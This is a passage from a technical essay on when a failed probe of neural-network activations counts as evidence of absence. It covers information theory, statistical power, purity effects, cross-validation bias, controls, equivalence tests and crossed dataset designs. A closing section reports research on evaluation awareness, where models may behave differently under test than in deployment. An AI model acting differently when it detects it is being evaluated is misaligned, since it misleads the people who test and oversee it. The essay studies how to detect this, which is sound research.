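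Whether a representation counts as linear thus depends on how the researcher defines the feature. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly.

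### Why "no information" is rarely the right reading

Othello-GPT's activations contained the colour of every disc all along. In principle, the same is true of most features in most language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, transformer language models produce different activations for different texts. They also ran billions of tests on six models without finding two texts with the same activations, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input text from the activations.

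If the activations determine the text, they also determine everything the text determines. Suppose the wording of each review determines whether it is positive. The activations then carry the full 1 bit of mutual information about praise, even if every probe performs at chance. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the activations determine the text even before training, so mutual information can't distinguish a network that has learned to represent praise from one with random weights.

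This argument has some limits. The proof assumes real numbers, but computers store activations with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions. Information also flows only forwards through a text, so a probe at the third word of a statement can fail because information about the fourth word is absent. Finally, a decoder that recovers the text may not easily recover the target. For example, it still needs to know some geography to label "Tripoli is a city in Libya" true.

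Similarly, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that recovering the input text has a single correct answer, but that this answer can be difficult to compute. For probes, too, the useful question is usually how easily a decoder can extract the target.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) nevertheless argues that the goal of probing should be to estimate mutual information, and that researchers should therefore use the best probe they can find. The reason is that a probe gives only a lower bound. If H(z) is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the activations and L is the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data, both in bits, then

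I(h; z) ≥ H(z) − L.

With two equally common classes, H(z) is 1 bit, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. The lower bound on mutual information is then zero, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. A null result from one probe therefore shows almost nothing about how much mutual information there is.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that suits null results better. Suppose someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it. Usable information therefore depends on a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes:

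I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

Here H_V(z) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach without the activations, and H_V(z | h) is the lowest it can reach with them. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Computation can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information to it but makes it readable. Similarly, a feature can be easier to read from a later layer of a network than from an earlier one.

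In a noise-free version of the Othello model, the activations have 0 bits of usable information about a disc's colour for linear probes, but 1 bit for probes with two hidden units. They also have 1 bit about the disc's owner for linear probes. The activations are the same in all three cases.

A null result from a linear probe is thus evidence that the activations contain little linearly usable information about the target as labelled. This assumes that training found close to the best linear probe, and whether it did depends on the amount of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests measuring both how accurate a probe can become and how much effort it takes to reach that accuracy. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. The length of the shortest message reflects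 both quantities.

### Other shapes, layers and tokens

Changing the labels made Othello-GPT's representation linearly decodable, but some features have shapes that linear probes can't capture for other reasons. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several counterexamples to the idea that networks represent every feature as a direction. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a GRU, a type of recurrent network, represents a token's position in concentric layers.

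Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both classes have the same mean, so a logistic probe stays at chance, while a probe that measures the distance from the centre separates them perfectly. The days of the week arranged in a circle are a milder case. A linear probe can pick out any single day, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, because these days alternate around the circle.

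A small nonlinear probe can detect such shapes, but a more powerful probe could compute a feature that the network itself does not. In the extreme case that Nanda describes, the probe would be a large model that reads the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from scratch. Its success would not show whether Othello-GPT had also worked out the board. Nonlinear probes had an error of at least 25% on the untrained network, so they could not simply have calculated the board from whatever traces of the moves a random network preserves.

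A probe's location in the network can matter as much as its form. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's attention step and 98.9% accurate right after it. Before that step, each token has information about only one move, and attention adds information about the earlier moves. Jayabahu's probes for a bit that the model had to compute stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching perfect accuracy, so probing only the first half of that network would have given a null result.

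### Features that barely move the activations

A network can also compute a feature perfectly even though that feature accounts for very little of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several unrelated features of the same input. In one experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The network learned to report both without errors on new inputs.

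In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured each feature's strength by regressing the activations on it, as an encoding probe does. At the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Yet the network relied on both, since moving the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the easy one.

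A linear probe can decode a feature even if it has low variance. The network reads both features from this layer with a linear output, so a linear probe with the same weights would decode both perfectly. But a low-variance feature is easier to miss, because the usual penalty on large weights favours high-variance directions. With few training texts, the probe may fit noise or stronger features instead.

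Simplifying the activations before probing can be worse. Many studies keep only the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In this experiment, the activations formed two clusters along the first two components, and the clusters depended entirely on the easy feature. A probe trained on those two would have found almost nothing about the hard feature, though the network output it correctly every time.

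Lampinen and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is that networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The second is that a hard feature can be computed in more ways than an easy one, and a network can spread it over several intermediate patterns that a regression on the final answer misses. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first and the regression included every pattern of the four relevant entries.

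A rare feature, present in 10% of the training data, also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of it. Difficulty alone doesn't predict how much variance a feature explains. In one experiment, ResNet image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Among the simple networks, those trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout (which randomly switches off units) represented the hard feature slightly more strongly by the end of training.

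### Is repeated failure evidence of absence?

Everyone in this debate agrees that one failed probe proves little. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but an adult may also succeed where the child gets stuck. Likewise, a small probe's success suggests that the larger network can exploit the information, but the probe's failure is poor evidence that the network can't.

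Yetman argues that if researchers try many kinds of probe and all of them fail, this is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the activations carry no information about the target or about any correlate that a probe could have used instead. In that case, the network probably relies on something like a look-up table of memorised responses.

Others are more cautious. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites Yonatan Belinkov's survey of probing for the view that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies a similar rule to experiments that intervene on activations. A negative result there supports only the verdict "not established", since the network may use a pathway the researchers did not test.

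For repeated failure to be strong evidence, the probes must be likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the network represents the target. If it does, a probe will detect it 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, the probe will always return a null. After one null, the probability that the network represents the target is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

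Suppose a feature is as likely to be present as absent, and a probe misses it 20% of the time when it is present and never detects it when it is absent. One null result lowers the probability that the feature is present to 17%, and eight independent nulls lower it to about 1 in 400,000. But if the 20% is instead the chance that the labels are wrong for this network, every probe fails when they are wrong, so eight nulls leave the probability at 17%, the same as one. The linear probes for black and white discs did poorly at all eight layers for this reason.

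Yetman's conclusion should also be worded more weakly. He defines information as mutual information, and if different texts produce different activations, no number of failed probes can show that mutual information is absent. Failed probes can support the claim that the network can't easily exploit the information, which is a separate condition in his account. Inferring a look-up table from this requires further evidence about the network's behaviour.

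Behaviour can be misleading too, as Yetman himself explains with the example of Maha, a driver collecting her children from school by an unfamiliar route. If she arrives, she may have used a map or followed a rule such as taking every right turn. She may also have a good map but fail to arrive because the roads are closed. Othello-GPT's nearly perfect record of legal moves therefore made it less likely that the model lacked a representation of the board, but didn't prove that it had one. The record gave researchers a good reason to keep looking after the linear probes failed.

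Doubting a null result requires a specific reason, because some untested form of representation is always possible. If that possibility were enough to dismiss a null result, no result could ever count against a representation. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A network that worked this way could use information that no simple probe would find. But this possibility applies equally to every feature and every network, so it is no reason to doubt one null result more than another.

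To show that a null result is weak evidence, a critic needs a specific alternative that the probes did not cover and a reason to expect it in the network being studied. In the Othello case, the alternative was that the network tracks whether the disc on each square belongs to the player about to move, and the reason was that it has to predict moves for both players.

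## When is a null result strong enough to count as evidence of absence?

With any kind of probe, a null result may be due to too little data. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 100 held-out reviews, half of them positive. Guessing gets about 50 right, but luck can raise the score. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the probe needs at least 59 correct answers to count as better than chance, because guessing reaches 59 only 4.4% of the time. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% reaches 59 only 24% of the time, which is the study's statistical power for an effect of that size. With 1,000 reviews, the probe would need 527 correct answers, or 52.7%.

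| True accuracy | Power with 100 reviews | Power with 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% | 93% |
| 60% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A null result is stronger evidence of absence when the test has more statistical power. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the network represents praise, and the probe's accuracy is 55% if it does. A null result lowers that chance only to 44% with 100 reviews, but to about 7% with 1,000.

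A researcher can calculate the number of test texts in advance. Let δ be the false-positive rate, 1 − γ the desired power, and z_q the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. To detect a true accuracy p when chance is 50%, the study needs about

n = [(0.5·z₁₋δ + √(p(1 − p))·z₁₋γ) / (p − 0.5)]²

test texts. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.84. Detecting an accuracy of 55% then takes about 620 texts, and detecting 60% takes about 150.

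### When only some texts carry the signal

A probe can score close to 50% even when the network represents the target strongly, if most of the test texts contain no trace of the target. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse this problem for probes that read a demographic attribute, such as gender, from a language model's activations. In many benchmarks every sentence has a marker of the attribute, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but most sentences in ordinary text have none.

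Hai and Li's model has two main quantities. The purity α is the share of texts that carry a marker. The separation s is the distance between the centres of the two marked classes, measured in standard deviations of the activations within a class (the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for different variances in different directions). Hai and Li assume that the two marked classes form Gaussian clusters of the same shape, and that unmarked texts, which carry no information about the label, form a third cluster of that shape midway between them.

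The best possible AUC follows from drawing one random text from each class:

- With probability α², both texts are marked. Their average scores differ by s, and the positive text scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one text is marked. The distance is then s/2, and the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
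- With probability (1 − α)², neither text is marked, and the probability is one half.

Adding these up gives what Hai and Li call the purity law:

AUC_max = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

For s = 2, the maximum is 0.92 when every text is marked and 0.65 when 30% are, even though the network represents the attribute equally well in both cases. Under these assumptions, nonlinear probes can't exceed the maximum either, because the unmarked texts carry no information about the attribute.

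### The smallest detectable share of marked texts

To find out whether a study could detect such an AUC, Hai and Li compare it with the variation expected by chance. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on n held-out texts, half from each class, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n + 1)/(3n²)) ≈ 1/√(3n).

For 100 texts, σ₀ is 0.058. An observed AUC must therefore exceed about 0.595 to be significant in a one-sided 5% test, and the true AUC must be about 0.644 for the test to have 80% power.

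When the signal is weak, the purity law simplifies to AUC_max − 0.5 ≈ αs/(2√π). Setting this equal to (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)σ₀ gives the smallest purity that the study can reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n).

For s = 2, n = 100, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the approximation gives an α* of about 0.25, which is slightly too low because solving the full purity law gives 0.29. If only a tenth of the texts were marked, the study would need about 790 test texts.

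In this formula, n is the number of held-out texts, not the number of training texts. The training set still matters, because the formula assumes the probe has found the best direction. In simulations where Hai and Li knew s exactly, trained probes needed a purity about 2 to 2.5 times as high as the formula predicts to reach a given detection rate.

In cross-validation, every text serves as a test text once, so n is the size of the whole dataset. But the scores are not independent, because probes for different folds share most of their training labels. When Hai and Li ran their full procedure on random noise, the AUC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula for σ₀ predicts, so they recommend multiplying σ₀ by 1.4 to be safe. In the example with s = 2 and 100 texts, this raises the smallest detectable purity from 0.29 to 0.42. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't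 solve the problem, because the data remain the same. When Hai and Li treated five repetitions as independent studies, 22% to 37% of the tests on noise gave a false positive instead of the intended 5%.

### Testing the purity law on language models

Hai and Li tested their predictions on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 680 marked sentences in matched pairs, plus 680 unmarked ones that used words such as "person". They gave the unmarked sentences random labels and mixed the two kinds in different proportions.

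With only marked sentences, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 30% marked sentences and 300 texts in total, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same models. The purity law predicts a maximum AUC of about 0.755 for this mixture. Across nine purities, the law's average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

This agreement supports the law's dependence on purity, but it is a weak test of its dependence on s. The estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, and for any s above 6.6 the law gives almost exactly 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2. The better evidence about s comes from simulated data, where the law's error was at most 0.006 when Hai and Li scored the texts along the true best direction.

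The large separations also show that a strong representation can't make up for a lack of marked texts. Hai and Li calculate that, with 300 texts, even perfectly separable markers must appear in about 5% to 6% of the texts for a test to have a 50% chance of detecting them.

The assumption that unmarked texts carry no signal held in these experiments because the labels were random, but it may fail in natural text. When Hai and Li applied the gender probes trained on marked sentences to unmarked sentences about occupations, the probes separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. If the labels in a dataset follow such stereotypes, unmarked texts carry some signal too, and counting markers underestimates it. In one test with such labels, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 at low purities instead of falling towards 0.5.

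Planning a study with this formula also requires a realistic value of s. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences, the estimated separation fell by about half. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. A value taken from template sentences would therefore overstate the power of a study of natural text.

Switching to a nonlinear probe can also reduce power. Linear probes detected the attribute in 69 of 72 comparisons on the language models, compared with 53 for small neural networks and 46 for kernel classifiers, which are both nonlinear. The nonlinear probes were fitting noise in the small training sets. When a linear probe has already failed, the failure of a nonlinear probe on a few hundred texts adds little evidence.

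### Scores below chance from splitting the data

When power is low, random variation can hide a real effect. The way a researcher splits the data can also systematically lower scores, even without the reversed confounds that caused the lie detectors' errors.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a new probe for each text on all the others, can produce accuracy below chance even when the probe ignores the activations. Suppose a dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and the probe always guesses the more common label in its training set. Holding out a positive review leaves 49 positive and 50 negative reviews for training, so the probe guesses "negative". It likewise guesses "positive" for every held-out negative review, so its accuracy is 0%.

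Real classifiers can show the same effect. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, point out that with N texts, the share of positive labels in the training set is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out text is positive than when it is negative. A regularised probe that finds no signal gives every text a score close to that share. In the example above, positive reviews would receive about 49.5% and negative ones about 50.5%. The difference is tiny, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so pooling the predictions from all folds gives an AUC near 0.

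On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression with leave-one-out cross-validation averaged 0.23. Random forests, whose predictions stayed further from the training average, scored 0.48. To correct the bias, Austin and colleagues remove one random training example of the class opposite to the held-out one, so every training set has the same class balance. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none scored below 0.4 after the correction. The splitting method can therefore make a weak but real signal look like a null or below-chance result.

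Larger folds reduce the bias, and folds with exactly the same class balance remove it. But balancing the classes doesn't balance every other feature of the texts. This caused a problem in the experiments on XOR directions in LLaMA-2-13B. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, a probe for true statements scored below 50%, and a reader asked how that was possible, since a probe that finds only noise should score about 50%.

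They settled on the train/test split as the explanation. There were 1,500 plain and 1,500 negated statements about cities, and the probes trained on a random 80% of each set, or 2,400 statements in total. Each activation vector had 5,120 numbers, so a probe could fit its training labels perfectly by using accidental patterns. If a feature is balanced between true and false statements in the whole dataset, a surplus of true statements with that feature in the training set leaves a surplus of false ones in the test set. Suppose 40 statements mention India, of which 20 are true. If the training set happens to include 18 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones, the probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. The test set then contains 2 true statements about India and 6 false ones, so this rule is right only 25% of the time.

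Matched pairs strengthen this link. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" differ only in the pronoun and have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that memorises the occupation will get the test sentence wrong. Hai and Li therefore kept both sentences of each pair in the same fold.

Using more texts reduces chance differences between the training and test sets. Drawing the two sets independently, with replacement, removes the link between them, although some texts may then appear in both. A researcher can also run the whole procedure on noise, as Hai and Li did. If the average score on noise is well below 50%, a score of 50% on the real activations may indicate a signal.

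### Positive controls

A power calculation relies on assumptions about the activations and the probe, whereas a positive control tests the procedure directly by applying it to a feature known to be present. If the procedure misses the control, its failure to find the target is little evidence that the target is absent.

Faivre, Dubois and colleagues (2019) included a control of this kind in *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes*. They wanted to know whether the brain still registers that an object doesn't fit the scene when the person can't see the picture. They scanned the brains of 18 people while showing them pictures of someone using a suitable or an unsuitable object, such as a man drinking from a bottle or from a flashlight. In one condition the pictures were clearly visible. In the other, images flashed immediately before and after each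 picture, so participants saw at most a vague glimpse of it.

For visible pictures, a linear classifier distinguished suitable from unsuitable objects in twelve brain regions, with accuracies between 53.8% and 58.7%. For invisible pictures, it did not score significantly above chance in any region. The success with visible pictures rules out some trivial explanations for this null result, such as a fault in the classifier or a poor choice of regions. The invisible pictures also produced a response in the visual areas of the brain, so the masking had not blocked them entirely.

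The control, decoding visible pictures, was easier than the target, decoding invisible ones. Earlier studies had found that brain responses to invisible pictures are usually weaker, and a method that barely detects a strong signal may miss a weak one. Average accuracy in the twelve regions was about 56% for visible pictures, where chance is 50%. If invisible pictures produced half that effect, accuracy would be 53%. Each participant contributed 32 activity patterns per condition, for a total of 576. If these patterns were independent, the standard error of the average accuracy would be about 2 percentage points, and a one-sided test would detect the smaller effect only about 40% of the time. Faivre and colleagues describe the study as probably underpowered.

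A good control should be about as hard to detect as the target. For example, a probe for a text's language would be a poor control for a lying probe, because language was among the strongest features in Qwen3-1.7B and lying was among the weakest. A better control would be a feature that the model has been shown to use, that moves the activations about as far as the target should, and that is as common in the dataset as the target.

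If no such feature is available, the researcher can plant one. This takes four steps:

1. Give the texts random labels that have nothing to do with their content.
2. Choose a random direction in the activations. Move the activations of texts labelled 1 a small distance along it, and move those of texts labelled 0 the same distance the other way.
3. Run the complete procedure, including the split, the choice of regularisation and the significance test.
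4. Repeat with new labels and directions, and count how often the procedure detects the planted feature.

The researcher varies the distance to measure how strong a feature must be for the procedure to detect it 80% of the time, and moves only a share α of the texts to imitate a feature that appears in only some of them. In Hai and Li's model, a perfect probe with 100 test texts could detect a separation of about s = 0.5 if every text carried the signal. The planted feature shows how much stronger the signal must be when a probe has to learn the signal's direction from limited data.

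However, a planted feature is linear by construction and has exactly the labels the researcher gave it. Planting one would not have revealed the problem with the Othello probes, which could have detected a planted direction for "black" and "white" while missing the model's own division into "mine" and "yours".

### Equivalence tests

A result that is not significantly above chance may still be compatible with a large effect. If a probe gets 50 of 100 reviews right, its true accuracy could still be 58%. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, meaning the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger.

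Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The researcher has to reject two hypotheses, that the true accuracy is at least 55% and that it is at most 45%. The test needs a lower limit because a score far below chance suggests a reversed confound or a faulty split, not an absence of information. With 1,000 balanced test reviews and a 5% error rate for each hypothesis, the probe passes if it classifies between 477 and 523 reviews correctly. A probe whose true accuracy is 50% passes about 86% of the time.

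A study with 100 reviews can't establish that a probe is within 5 points of chance, even if the probe gets exactly half of them right. Rejecting an accuracy of 55% requires at most 46 correct answers, and rejecting 45% requires at least 54, so no score meets both requirements.

With a very large test set, a result can be significantly above chance and still pass the equivalence test. For example, 5,150 correct answers out of 10,000 are very unlikely to come from guessing, but they also rule out an accuracy of 55%. The activations then contain some information about the target, but less than the researcher decided would matter.

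A small average effect can come from a few texts with a strong signal. If a probe is always right on one text in ten and at chance on the rest, its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. With a margin of 5 points, this feature would count as negligible, although a safety monitor might depend on those texts. The researcher should therefore set the margin before seeing the result, taking into account the share of texts likely to carry the signal.

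### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed result if the effect exists, divided by its probability if there is no effect. By convention, researchers often treat a factor above 3 as support for the effect, a factor below 1/3 as support for its absence, and anything in between as inconclusive. Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore distinguish evidence of absence from a lack of evidence.

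Suppose a probe gets k of n balanced reviews right, and compare an accuracy of 55% with chance. The Bayes factor is

BF = (0.55/0.5)^k × (0.45/0.5)^(n−k).

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the result if the probe's true accuracy is 55%, divided by its probability if the true accuracy is 50%. If the probe gets 50 of 100 answers correct, the ratio is 0.61, which is inconclusive. If it gets 500 of 1,000 correct, the proportion is the same but the ratio is about 1/150, which is strong evidence against an accuracy of 55%.

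The Bayes factor also depends on the effect size assumed under the alternative. If the alternative is an accuracy of 70% instead of 55%, 50 correct out of 100 gives a Bayes factor of about 1/6,000. Researchers often don't know what accuracy to expect, so they spread the alternative evenly over all values from 50% to 100%. The factor is then about 1/8, largely because most of that range consists of high accuracies that the data easily rule out. The same 100 reviews still provide very little evidence about an accuracy of 55%. Researchers who report a Bayes factor for a null result should therefore state which effects the alternative covers, and preferably how the factor changes for smaller ones.

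For the invisible pictures, Faivre and colleagues calculated Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 in every region, so the data supported neither the claim that the brain registers the unsuitable object nor the claim that it doesn't. Even for visible pictures, the factor exceeded 3 in only seven of the twelve regions, which again suggests that the study could detect only fairly strong effects. Faivre and colleagues concluded that their findings don't support unconscious processing but can't rule it out.

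### What to report

A null report should allow readers to work out which effects the study could have missed. For the probe for praise, such a report might read as follows:

> A logistic-regression probe on the last token's activations at layer 20 had an AUC of 0.51 (90% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.54) on 1,000 held-out reviews, half of them positive. The equivalence margin, fixed before the test, was an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. On the same activations, the probing procedure detected 84 of 100 planted features whose average AUC was 0.55. On random noise, its average AUC was 0.50. About 60% of the reviews contain an explicit judgement of the film.

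The confidence interval lies within the margin, so the result passes the equivalence test. The planted features show that the procedure would probably have found an effect at the edge of the margin, and the run on noise shows that the split did not push the score down. The last sentence gives the purity, which a reader needs to tell a weak feature from a rare one.

The report should also list every layer, token position, type of probe and set of labels the researcher tried, since the null result covers only those. Here the null result supports the claim that the last token at layer 20 contains little linearly readable information about praise as labelled, but not the claim that the network has no representation of praise.

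If the interval extends beyond the margin, or the procedure misses most of the planted features, Hai and Li recommend calling the result "underpowered". In a bias audit, the auditor then can't certify the model as unbiased and should state how many more texts the test would need.

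## Which dataset designs keep features apart?

A study can't separate the target feature from a confound that always occurs with it, even with high statistical power. Researchers who build their own dataset can avoid this by choosing which combinations of features to include.

### Crossing the target with its confounds

In a crossed design, every value of the target occurs with every value of each confound, ideally equally often. Suppose a researcher wants to probe for praise in reviews and suspects that topic and format are confounds. The target has two values (positive and negative), topic has four (films, books, restaurants and hotels), and format has three (prose, list, and question and answer). This gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 cells. With 50 reviews per cell, the dataset has 1,200.

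Each of the 12 combinations of topic and format has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. A probe that uses only topic and format, even in combination, can therefore do no better than 50% accuracy.

Even when a dataset balances each confound separately, a combination of confounds can still predict the label. Suppose a dataset has positive film reviews in prose, positive hotel reviews in lists, negative film reviews in lists and negative hotel reviews in prose. Half the reviews are positive for each topic and for each format. But topic and format together determine the label, so a probe could score perfectly if the network has a direction for their XOR.

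The main drawback of crossing is that each added feature multiplies the number of cells. A feature with two values would double the 24 cells to 48, so the researcher would need 2,400 reviews to keep 50 per cell, or would have only 25 per cell. Small cells also make it hard to see where a probe fails. If a probe is 80% accurate, the standard error is about 1 percentage point over all 1,200 reviews but nearly 6 points for a single cell of 50. Crossing also doesn't address confounds the researcher hasn't thought of.

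### Empty cells

The table shows how empty cells reintroduce the confounds. Every remaining cell has 50 reviews, and half of the reviews in each dataset are positive.

| Empty cells | Reviews | Best accuracy from topic and format alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 50% |
| Positive hotel lists and negative film Q&As | 1,100 | 55% |
| All positive lists and all negative Q&As | 800 | 75% |
| All except positive Q&As and negative lists | 400 | 100% |

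In the last dataset, praise and format are aliased, although praise and topic are fully crossed. The dataset with 800 reviews is easier to fix because its 400 prose reviews include both positive and negative reviews on every topic. The researcher can train and test a probe on the prose reviews alone, but the result applies only to prose.

When features have many values, a few missing combinations may hardly matter. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, leaving out the 26 combinations in which the two letters were the same. Knowing the small letter rules out one of 26 large letters, which raises the accuracy of a guess only from 3.8% to 4.0%.

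### Counterbalancing

Some confounds come from the procedure rather than the items, so the researcher can vary them freely. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) gives an example from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants saw pictures of animate and inanimate objects and pressed one of two buttons to classify each one. If the left button had always meant "animate", a classifier could have decoded the category from the brain signals for the button press alone.

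Grootswagers and colleagues therefore swapped the buttons after each seven-minute block, so that each category went with both buttons. Psychologists call this counterbalancing. It works only if the training data include blocks with both button assignments. As a check, researchers can also train a classifier on blocks with one assignment and test it on blocks with the other. A classifier that relied on the button press would get nearly every trial wrong.

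The same problem can arise when a language model has to answer "A" for true statements and "B" for false ones. Activations just before the answer may reflect the letter rather than the truth of the statement, so researchers should swap the letters in half of the prompts.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only by a small edit that changes the target. In the earlier model, h = z·u + c·v + noise, both texts have the same c, so the difference between their activations is 2u plus noise, however strong the confound is. Taking this difference cancels every feature that the two texts share, including ones the researcher hasn't noticed.

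Minimal pairs can't separate the target from features that change with it. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", on a benchmark of 67 tasks with 1,000 pairs each. They also trained classifiers on averages of GloVe vectors. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, so these averages carry no information about word order. The classifiers still had F1 scores above 0.9 (1 is perfect) on 26 of the tasks.

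One possible reason is that a single word reveals whether a sentence is grammatical. In one task, "The truck has clearly tipped over" is grammatical and "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. If "ever" mostly appears in the ungrammatical sentences, a probe only has to detect that word. He et al. left the 26 tasks out of their later analyses.

A better remedy is to use each word equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. "The cat annoys" and "the cats annoy" are grammatical, while "the cats annoys" and "the cat annoy" are not. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the subject nor the verb predicts grammaticality by itself. A sentence is ungrammatical when exactly one of the two is plural, which is an XOR that a linear probe can't compute from averaged word vectors.

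Splitting matched pairs between training and test data can push a probe's scores below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe that was 24% accurate at one layer when a random split separated the pairs, and 56% accurate when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

### Evaluation context and benchmark format

Research on evaluation awareness shows how much a crossed design can change a result. If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use ("deployment"), the test results are misleading. To find out whether a model recognises tests, researchers usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that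 use only prompt length or special tokens, but these baselines don't cover every difference in layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed context with format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

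The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests as multiple-choice questions or maths problems.

Prompt length was another confound, with a median of 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for user requests. Length has too many values to cross easily, so Devbunova matched it by dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drawing the same number of user requests from each bin. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. Matching only the average length could have left one group with more very short and very long prompts.

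The matched requests are longer than typical ones, so they represent ordinary use less well. Matching also controls only for the features the researcher matches. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) matches length and format when it compares sentences in which a model mentions being tested with sentences from reasoning that never mentions it.

Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual probe learned only from benchmark questions and free-form user requests, while the crossed probe learned from all four cells. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as evaluation.

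| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation prompts | User requests | Reformatted user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe averaged 51% accuracy over the four cells, and the crossed probe averaged 98%. Results were similar at the other reported layers.

Both probes used activations from the same layer of the same model. The usual probe gave false positives for nearly all the reformatted requests and a false null for the conversational evaluation prompts, where it detected no sign of evaluation. The crossed probe could tell the two contexts apart in both formats.

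Two further checks support the conclusion that the usual probe depended on format. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests in a formal, academic tone but left them free-form, and the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. In the second, Devbunova removed answers that the rewriting had mistakenly added to some of the reformatted requests. With those answers included, the probe had classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation, so the answers had made the effect of format look smaller than it was.

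### Could the crossed probe be reading the source?

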